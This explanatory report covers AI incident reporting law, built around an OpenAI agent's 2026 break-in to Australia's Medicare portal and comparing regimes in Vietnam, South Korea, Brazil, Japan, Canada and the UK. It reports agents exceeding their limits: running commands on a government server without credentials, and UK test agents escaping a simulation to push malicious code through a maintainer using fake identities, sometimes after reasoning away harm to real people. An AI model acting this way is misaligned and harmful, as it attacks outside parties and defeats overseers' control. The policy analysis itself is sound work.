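Australia, like India, learned from a developer that an AI agent had entered its systems. On 24 September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. His government has since promised a regulator for AI companies and a duty to report incidents. Parliament hasn't passed laws to create either, so a developer that discovered a similar break-in today could still choose whether to tell anyone.

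### Policy before the breach

In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Five months later it was still consulting on what "high risk" meant and how to turn the guardrails into law, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. It dropped the plan in December 2025 in favour of existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute, which cannot make a company disclose an incident.

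Greg Sadler, who leads the Australian charity Good Ancestors, had already argued that existing laws left a gap. He was the lead author of a study in which 64 experts assessed five threats from AI. The vast majority found current laws inadequate for all five. Sadler accepted that the medical and aviation regulators could manage AI in their own fields, but said no regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose models (EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025)).

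Albanese changed course in July 2026, when he confirmed that the government would try to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He didn't yet know about the Medicare breach, so it can't explain that decision, but it probably shaped what the government now wants the law to contain, especially on reporting.

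### What happened between June and September

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then went to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregated figures. Without an account or password, the agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

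Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most precise timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. All times are for eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in California when the agent broke in, so some press reports give that date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
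| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
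| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government was angrier about the delay and the use of an inbox meant for security tips from the public.

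OpenAI already had evidence that an AI agent had breached a government website when two Australian agencies published work on this risk, but neither agency knew about the breach. The AI Safety Institute released its study of multi-agent systems on 10 August. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, warned organisations with online services that agents might find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale" (ASD (2026)).

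Accounts differ on how many systems the agent entered. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) links to an earlier report that counts four, and quotes the government's 10 November press release as saying the agent "had infiltrated government websites". But officials have described only one break-in, at the Medicare portal. In September Albanese named three other sites that the agent may have contacted: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and Victoria's health department. Marles said those contacts appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information.

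That description is hard to accept for the health institute because, according to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data there. The public evidence supports one break-in, one failed attempt and two apparently ordinary visits. The government's review may have found more, but the government has not published the findings.

### What the rapid review recommended

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, with help from cybersecurity officials, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review would determine whether existing laws, governance and information sharing were adequate for a cyber incident involving AI. It would make recommendations on "reporting obligations, thresholds, pathways, and systems", and on what AI companies should have to tell the government. It would also examine how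 agencies pass warnings to each other and whether current penalties deter such incidents.

These terms concern cybersecurity. A chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion falls outside them unless somebody has also attacked a computer system.

The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. Three matter most for reporting and enforcement:

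- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The scope is wide, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents".
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses. One option is legal protection for those who disclose them, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".
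- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence for a developer whose model causes harm and that "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

A government can accept a recommendation to consider something and later decide against it. Some coverage left out this distinction, including the headline of Head Topics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. Albanese also blurred the distinction. He told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

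"Misaligned behaviour" usually means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, whether or not it harms anyone. A duty based on recommendation 3 could therefore cover what the OECD calls hazards as well as what it calls incidents. With billions of agent runs to review, developers would need a threshold for what to report.

### What the government has promised

On the same day, the government went further than the review and said that it would legislate. It plans six obligations for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by an Australian law firm. The companies would have to:

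- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these obligations with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government hasn't defined a frontier AI company beyond a reference to the most sophisticated models. It also hasn't said what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, or whether penalties could fall on directors.

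If the hospital with the triage chatbot were in Melbourne, the planned duty would not cover the hospital or the local firm that built the chatbot. It might cover the American developer of the underlying model, but that developer would probably never hear about the patient.

| Measure | What has happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-bound safety reporting | The government accepted a recommendation to consider it | No legal duty |
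| Rapid notification by frontier companies | The government announced it as one of six obligations | Planned for a 2027 bill |
| AI safety regulator | The government announced it | Planned for the same legislation |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | The government accepted a recommendation to consider options | No decision to create it |
| National AI standards | The government promised details by the end of 2026 | Not in force |

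The timetable seems to have slipped. The government had hoped to introduce legislation on the standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The government now expects to publish further details by the end of the year and take the legislation to parliament in 2027.

A parliamentary committee on AI has since made more detailed proposals. On 2 December, Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarised the committee's final report, which contains 46 recommendations. These do not change current law. The committee wants clear deadlines for incident reports and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI laboratories. Evaluators could work through the international network of AI safety institutes to assess companies that train models abroad.

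The committee also wants to extend the limited-use protections mentioned in recommendation 4. As in the compromise suggested for India's database, regulators could penalise a company only on evidence they had gathered independently of its report. This would work less well if most of the evidence were on the company's own servers in California, because Australian investigators might have trouble obtaining it independently even if they knew what to look for.

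### Would a 24-hour or 72-hour deadline have helped?

Australia already has a 72-hour deadline for reporting ransomware payments, so a similar limit for AI incidents is plausible. A stricter law might allow only 24 hours. The government would also have to decide whether to count from when the incident happens or from when the company discovers it.

OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August at the latest. If that counts as the date of discovery, the four possible deadlines work out like this:

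| Deadline | Expiry date | Improvement on 10 September | Could OpenAI have met it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the break-in | 20 June | 82 days | No, because it didn't know |
| 72 hours after the break-in | 22 June | 80 days | No, because it didn't know |
| 24 hours after discovery | 13 August | 28 days | Yes |
| 72 hours after discovery | 15 August | 26 days | Yes |

The choice of starting point matters far more than the choice between 24 and 72 hours, because it makes a difference of 54 days rather than two.

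If the deadline ran from the break-in, OpenAI would have missed it before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to watch their agents as they run, but it would also punish a developer that searched its old records and reported an incident it found there. OpenAI found this breach in a review of past runs, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other platforms.

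A deadline that runs from discovery would have removed almost all of the 29 days that OpenAI waited after recording the breach. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and on its own it could reward companies that don't look hard for breaches. It would probably be better to combine the deadline with a separate duty to monitor agents, which the government could write into the planned obligation on security controls.

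The law would also have to define discovery. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* quotes OpenAI as saying that, between finding the activity and notifying the government, it was "validating and investigating the facts". If the reporting period began only once a company had confirmed every detail, OpenAI could argue that it began in September. Parliament could avoid this by starting the period when a company reasonably suspects an incident, and by accepting a short first report with details to follow. The email OpenAI eventually sent was only five paragraphs long.

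Services Australia began to check the flaw and strengthen its defences on 14 September. If it had received a report on 13 August, it could have started about four weeks sooner and left less time for someone with worse intentions to find the same flaw.

A reporting deadline for companies would not have fixed the delays inside the government. OpenAI's email went unread for 35 and a half hours because staff checked the inbox once a day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. If OpenAI had written to the same address on 13 August and officials had moved at the same pace, the prime minister's office would have known on about 22 August. The 72-hour deadline would have expired on a Saturday, when a report might have waited even longer for someone to investigate it. A duty officer who takes reports at any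 hour would help more here than a shorter deadline.

The government's systems also failed to detect the break-in themselves, and Albanese said investigators would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The rapid review was asked, among other things, to recommend ways to strengthen government networks against AI vulnerabilities, according to PM&C.

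Services Australia's record shows that an agency can miss deadlines when nobody enforces them. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches, 117 of them at least 50 days after becoming aware of the breach. An internal audit found that it was also missing a legal limit of 30 days for assessing breaches (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). OpenAI's 29 days were quicker, but the comparison is rough because many of the agency's cases involved customers whom scammers had tricked into giving away their details, and these may take longer to assess than a flaw in one portal.

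### Companies, engineers and investors

OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and its response. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology in October, when he appeared with Anthropic before the parliamentary committee. Both companies told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so.

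Their support makes commercial sense. A company that reports voluntarily gets bad publicity that a rival can avoid by not reporting, and requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage. It is also easier to agree to a duty in principle than to a 24-hour limit or large fines, and the government had proposed neither when the companies gave evidence.

Sadler's argument supports putting the duty on developers. He compared making Australian businesses responsible for risks inside a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The Medicare breach is an even clearer case, because Services Australia hadn't bought or used the agent. Only OpenAI had the records of what its agent had done.

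The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, is more concerned with who will test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. It wants clear requirements for those people's skills. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The society's members would benefit from such requirements, but the question is fair, because a regulator that receives a report within 24 hours needs somebody who can read an agent's logs and tell whether the developer's explanation is right.

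Criminal law is the most contentious part of the plan. The Australian Federal Police said in early November that it had received no formal report of a crime and saw no need for further action at that stage. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a Government*. Computer crime laws apply more easily to a human hacker who means to break in than to a company whose agent does so against its wishes. The suggested "failure to prevent" offence would shift attention to the company's precautions, so prosecutors in a case like this one could ask why OpenAI had let an agent without the usual safeguards work on the open internet.

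Some fear that the threat of prison for executives could drive away investment. Head Topics suggests that companies might hesitate to approve data centres in Australia, though it names no company that has said so. Losing investment would matter to the government. It wants developers to train models in Australia, partly to gain more influence over them, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre on the edge of Sydney, as The Straits Times reports.

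The six obligations give companies little reason to build elsewhere, because they would apply to every frontier company operating in Australia, wherever it keeps its computers. A criminal offence might give them more reason, since executives and staff in Sydney would be easier to prosecute than those in San Francisco. The government could reduce this deterrent by limiting criminal penalties to serious misconduct, such as deliberately hiding an incident, and punishing late reports with fines.

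## Which other countries require AI incidents to be reported?

Vietnam's AI law already requires both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them to report serious incidents to the government within days, a duty similar to the one Australia is planning. South Korea's AI Basic Act is narrower. It requires companies with very large models to prepare for safety incidents, but doesn't clearly require them to report each one. Brazil has a bill with a reporting clause. Japan, Canada and the UK have no general duty to report AI incidents, although a company there may have to report an AI failure under another law, for example if it exposes personal data.

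| Country | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Providers and deployers | A serious incident, including a risk of significant harm | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days | Ministry of Science and Technology, through a portal | Orders to suspend, withdraw or reassess the system | In force, with grace periods for older systems |
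| South Korea | Companies with AI systems above a computing threshold | Having such a system, rather than each incident | None in the Act for single incidents | Ministry of Science and ICT | Corrective orders, then fines of up to 30 million won | In force, with most fines deferred |
| Brazil | Developers and deployers | A serious security incident | A "reasonable" period for the authority to define | The competent authority | Fines of up to R$50 million per violation | Bill, passed by the Senate only |
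| Japan | Nobody | None | None | None, but the government can investigate | Guidance and advice | Act in force |
| Canada | Nobody | None | None | None, but signatories of a code keep their own records | None | Voluntary code |
| UK | Nobody | None | None | None | None | MPs have proposed a duty |

### Vietnam's duty covers some near misses

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. The English text on the government's news site, Báo Chính phủ, defines a serious incident as an event during the operation of an AI system that causes or risks causing significant harm to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment. Disruption of information systems critical to national security also counts.

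In Vietnam, an event can be a serious incident even if it only risks causing harm, so hospitals may have to report close calls. These could include events that the OECD would call serious hazards, such as the chest-pain case in which a nurse steps in. A dangerous ability that a laboratory finds before anyone uses the model probably falls outside the definition, because the system isn't yet in operation. "Public order" is the vaguest item on the list, and officials could use it to demand reports about political content as well as accidents.

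Vietnam's government set the deadlines in Decree 142, released in May. Providers and deployers must send a preliminary report within 72 hours for urgent incidents or five working days for other serious ones, and a follow-up report within 15 days, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The 72 hours start when the incident is discovered. Providers and deployers must also preserve the relevant logs and data. Earlier drafts set stricter deadlines, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

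Suppose a hospital in Da Nang, Vietnam, learns at 3 pm on a Friday that its chatbot recommended an antacid to a woman who was having a heart attack. If the incident is urgent, the first report is due by 3 pm on Monday. Otherwise the hospital has until the following Friday. The firm that supplied the chatbot must also report. Two reports on one event complicate the statistics, but the hospital knows what happened to the patient and the firm knows which version of the product was running.

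Both reports go to a national portal run by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry also uses the portal to issue identification codes for AI systems and publish a list of them, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. These codes could serve as the shared reference number that the OECD's 29 fields lack.

The authority verifies each report and guides the response. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence*, it can also order a system to be temporarily suspended, withdrawn or reassessed. This power is stronger than those of most AI safety institutes. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) adds that the law creates a national database of AI systems, which officials can use for monitoring and later inspections.

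An organisation that reports an incident through the portal must also comply with any cybersecurity, data protection or sector rules that cover the incident. A Vietnamese hospital could therefore have to file several reports on one incident, as an Indian phone company might.

Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) explains that systems already in operation on 1 March 2026 have a grace period of 12 months, or 18 months in health care, education and finance. A triage chatbot that the Da Nang hospital launched in January 2026 may therefore be exempt from reporting until September 2027. Low numbers of reports from hospitals and banks before then would be weak evidence of how safe their systems are, and an increase afterwards could be due to the law alone.

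### South Korea asks large developers to manage incidents

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen divides the law's main duties into tracks, including transparency rules for generative AI and safety requirements for frontier models. The incident duty is in the safety track, under Article 32.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI operators whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power during training. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations, the same figure that California uses. These operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They then submit the results of these measures to the science minister, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for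 AI Governance*.

Submitting the results of safety measures is different from reporting an incident. Under a draft notice from the ministry, companies would submit their results within three months of confirmation that a system is covered and within one month of a material change, according to the law firm Baker Botts. If a developer filed its results in June and one of its agents broke into a customer's network in July, the ministry might not hear about it for months unless the break-in led to a material change or the final notice added a separate deadline.

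The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the software industry association BSA commented on it. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), BSA asked the ministry to wait until work on revising the Act was complete. BSA's members include AI suppliers, which gain from a delay. But companies would also waste effort if they built a reporting process around a notice that the ministry then had to rewrite.

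The computing threshold excludes most organisations that use AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) lists health care among the areas where AI can be "high-impact", so a triage chatbot in Seoul could have to meet extra requirements. The duty to monitor and respond to safety incidents would apply only if the chatbot's underlying system passed the threshold, and it would then fall mainly on the model's developer.

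South Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* and Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, or disobeying a corrective order. Poor incident management isn't itself grounds for a fine, so the ministry would first have to order the company to improve and then show that it had disobeyed.

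The ministry will generally defer fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. This exception lets officials investigate a fatal accident immediately, but it probably doesn't help them learn from the near misses that came before it.

The Act may change before fines begin. The government promulgated an amended version on 20 January, two days before the Act took effect, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Lawmakers introduced nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose grave risks to national security or public safety. Another would make companies define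 an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Either bill could extend the Act to models below the computing threshold.

In November a presidential committee on AI strategy adopted principles for sorting through such bills. The government will consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 세계일보's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*. Lawmakers had proposed 477 AI bills since the current National Assembly opened, compared with 170 in all of the previous one. The committee also wants a rapid response when a risk to life or basic rights becomes real. A clear duty to report individual incidents would help officials learn of them in time to respond quickly.

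### Brazil's clause is still in a bill

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Under the Senate's text, developers and deployers would have to report serious security incidents to the competent authority. These incidents include risks to people's lives, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights.

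Brazil's AI bill would require incidents to be reported within a "reasonable" period, which the authority would define. The country's data protection agency already gives organisations three working days to report serious breaches of personal data, so a similar limit for AI is plausible. Fines under the bill could reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per violation.

The reporting clause is part of a much larger dispute over the bill. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, examined the clause in a study that also covers risk categories, civil liability and supervision. A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Data Privacy Brasil (2025) also proposed new wording for each chapter in a separate document for the committee's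 advisers. Deputies could change who must report, or which incidents count as serious, before they vote.

In May 2026 the bill was due to return to the Chamber's agenda alongside a government bill to create a national system for regulating AI. The government bill matters for incident reporting because companies need to know which authority to report to, and that authority needs staff to read the reports. A column in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the main bill, if left unchanged, could create the legal uncertainty it is meant to end. If the Chamber amends the main bill, the bill must go back to the Senate, so the reporting duty might not take effect soon even if the Chamber votes in favour.

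### Japan investigates and Canada relies on a code

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, lets the government investigate AI incidents but does not require anyone to report them. Officials collect information about AI and analyse cases in which its improper use has harmed people's rights or interests. They can then advise the companies involved. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the Act sets no fines for those that refuse.

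This works best when a failure is already public. If a chatbot in Osaka produced abusive images of real people, victims and journalists would probably alert officials. But if a hospital noticed a dangerous AI answer before anyone was harmed, it could keep quiet, and the government would not know to investigate.

Canada's government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Developers that sign it promise to keep a database of the incidents people report after a system's release and to use it in fixing problems, but the code doesn't require them to send the database to the government. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have required those responsible for high-impact systems to notify a minister if use of a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

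### The British argument over central reporting

Britain relies on separate regulators for fields such as medicine and finance. *AI incident reporting*, a paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience think tank, argues that this leaves the government without an up-to-date picture of AI failures. Some regulators collect incident reports, but a problem with a general-purpose model may fall outside every regulator's field, in which case the government learns about it from the news.

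Shaffer Shane lists several kinds of incident that could go unseen, including misaligned agents, disinformation campaigns that use AI, wrong decisions about people's benefits, and chatbots that act as companions or therapists. For the last of these, he cites a Belgian man whom an AI system encouraged to end his own life in 2023. None of these incidents would necessarily involve a hacked network or a leak of personal data, so the existing duties might not apply.

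He proposes that the government start with its own use of AI. Under a national transparency standard, public bodies already publish records of the algorithms they use, and the government could add incident reports to that standard. Officials would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and the technology department would build up staff to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database. Like the Indian subcommittee's plan to begin with public bodies, this would not cover incidents inside private AI laboratories, but the government would learn how many reports arrive and what handling them requires.

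Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 safety incidents in the news since 2014. The figure has the weaknesses of any press count, but the argument doesn't really depend on it, because one unreported misaligned agent is enough to show the gap in incident reporting.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) names the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of ten gaps in British AI safety. The criticism also covers near misses, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that developers will disclose incidents. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers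 to pause training and suspend services.

A reporting law would also need an agreed threshold. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from the institute. Otherwise, one developer might report every agent that exceeds its instructions while another reports none.

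The British government prefers an international agreement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for developers to be "quick to report incidents" as part of a "Manchester Compact". Britain will pursue the compact as chair of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact doesn't exist yet, and Burnham hasn't proposed a deadline or a penalty.

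Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds defended this approach on 6 December. Most frontier models come from the US and China, and he fears that Britain could lose access to them if it regulates alone. He said that having rules with "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having companies and no rules, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

Reynolds was answering a question about forcing developers to allow independent tests of their models. A duty to report incidents is less demanding, since a developer can release its model first and report only if something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents. Reynolds may be right about compulsory testing, but the fear of losing access is a weaker argument against compulsory reporting.

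### A public institute investigates its own failure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of an AI incident in August 2026, although no AI law required it to tell the public. In July, the institute was testing how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network, and some of the agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm outside the tests. One of the 10 runs involved an OpenAI model, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5. That model's rate of about one in five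 can't be applied to ordinary use, because the agents had internet access and the developers' protective filters were off.

The institute also described its own mistakes. It had kept giving agents open internet access without reconsidering the risk as models improved. Some runs contained a configuration error that made the task look impossible by the intended route. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. They stopped the tests within about an hour.

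It promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests and extra checks that each task is solvable. It also told the software platform and other affected parties before publishing its account. Another laboratory could use this account to look for the same weaknesses in its own tests, which it couldn't do with a bare statement that an agent had misbehaved.

AISI (2026) followed with a second investigation on 23 October, to find out how far misalignment had contributed to the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when researchers asked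 it directly.

The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. The first investigation led mainly to changes in the institute's own security, while the second, three months after the event, gave developers a problem to work on in their models. This is a reason to ask for follow-up reports as well as quick notices.

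The institute still chose what to publish about itself. It planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but had not settled the scope when it released the first account. The institute could report to the regulator the MPs proposed, if it existed, instead of judging its own conduct. Under Vietnam's definition, a similar attempt might have counted as a serious incident even though it failed, because it put cybersecurity at risk.

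### Which duties reach foreign developers?

Vietnam's reporting duty has the broadest scope as written. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Decree 142 applies to providers, developers, deployers and users of AI systems in Vietnam, including foreign ones. Foreign providers of certain high-risk systems must also open a local office or appoint a representative. Tilleke & Gibbins warns that the decree doesn't clarify the scope of this requirement, so its application to services run entirely from abroad is uncertain.

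South Korea has a clearer way of contacting large foreign companies. Those above certain size thresholds must name a local representative to deal with the government, so the ministry can send orders to someone in Seoul. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, officials expected OpenAI and Google to need a representative. But the Act doesn't require the representative to report each incident, and a $20,000 fine would have little effect on companies of that size.

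Suspending a product is a more serious threat. If an American developer refused to explain why its model had failed in Da Nang, Vietnam's authorities could order the hospital to stop using the chatbot. The developer would lose little from one hospital but more from a country of about 100 million people, although a national suspension would also deprive local businesses and patients of the service. The strongest part of Reynolds' argument is that small countries have less leverage.

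None of these powers works well against a developer that has no product in the country. An agent on a server in San Francisco could break into a ministry in Hanoi or Seoul, as OpenAI's did in Australia, even if no one there had bought it. The draft Korean decree covered conduct abroad that affects the domestic market, but a break-in at a government website may not count as a market effect. China's cybersecurity rules require the victim to report, and Australia's planned duty would cover only companies that want to operate there.

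Incidents are harder still to handle when a model's weights can be downloaded. A local firm can build a chatbot on such a model without signing a contract with the developer or telling it. The developer then has no logs of the conversations and cannot withdraw the model. The local firm and the hospital would have to report what they know and fix the application themselves.

Duties on local deployers are therefore the easiest to enforce, since a hospital, for example, can't move abroad to avoid inspection. Vietnam's law includes such duties. To explain a failure, though, a hospital may need records that only its foreign supplier holds, so its contract should guarantee access to them. If the contract required the supplier to hand over logs within 48 hours of a request, a hospital that asked immediately would have a day left to meet Vietnam's 72-hour deadline.

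## Do reporting systems receive reports, and do the reports lead to fixes?

Vietnam's reporting duty is nine months old, and many hospitals and banks there are still in their grace period. It is too early to tell whether a national AI incident reporting system gets the reports it needs, so the best evidence comes from older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, covers nine of them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Its cases are all American, and it does not weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs.

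### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices. This table shows those choices for two systems in force and one proposal, the IIT Madras plan for India's database.

| Choice | Options | China's cybersecurity measures | Vietnam's AI law | India's proposed database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone to account | Fast response, with penalties for silence | Mostly accountability | Mostly learning |
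| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims, outsiders, governments | Network operators, to the CAC or other authorities | Providers and deployers, to the science ministry | Organisations and the public, to a national board |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Security | All three | All three |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Mostly harm | Harm and some near misses | Mostly harm |
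| Compulsion | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory for high-risk systems, voluntary for others |
| Who knows the reporter's name | Everyone, only the recipient, or nobody | The authorities | The authorities | The board, but not the public |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit, regulatory action | Officials pass serious cases upwards | The ministry verifies the report and can suspend the system | Publication without names, and possible action by a regulator |

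Wei and Heim use "hazard" more narrowly than the OECD does, to mean a flaw in the system itself. For example, if a chatbot misreads a local word for chest pain, that flaw is a hazard. The hazard becomes a "situation" once a hospital puts the chatbot on a website. It is a "near miss" if the chatbot gives a bad answer and a nurse catches it in time.

A reporting system's goal matters most because the other choices depend on it. An engineer will describe a mistake frankly to somebody who wants to prevent the next one, unless that person can also fine the company. Wei and Heim found that systems meant both to prevent mistakes and to penalize companies are rare for this reason, and they suggest building separate systems. India's plan tries to do both, because its reports could also lead to penalties.

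Another lesson is to collect reports from many kinds of people. Airlines and airports now report an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the US, and at least ten smaller reporting systems supplement the main one. Members of the public rarely go to the government first. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. A health ministry will therefore miss most patients' complaints unless it requires hospitals and developers to pass them on.

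### Fifty years of aviation reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

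The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. It is voluntary and confidential, and is run by NASA, the US space agency, because NASA does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate them, pays for the system but, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

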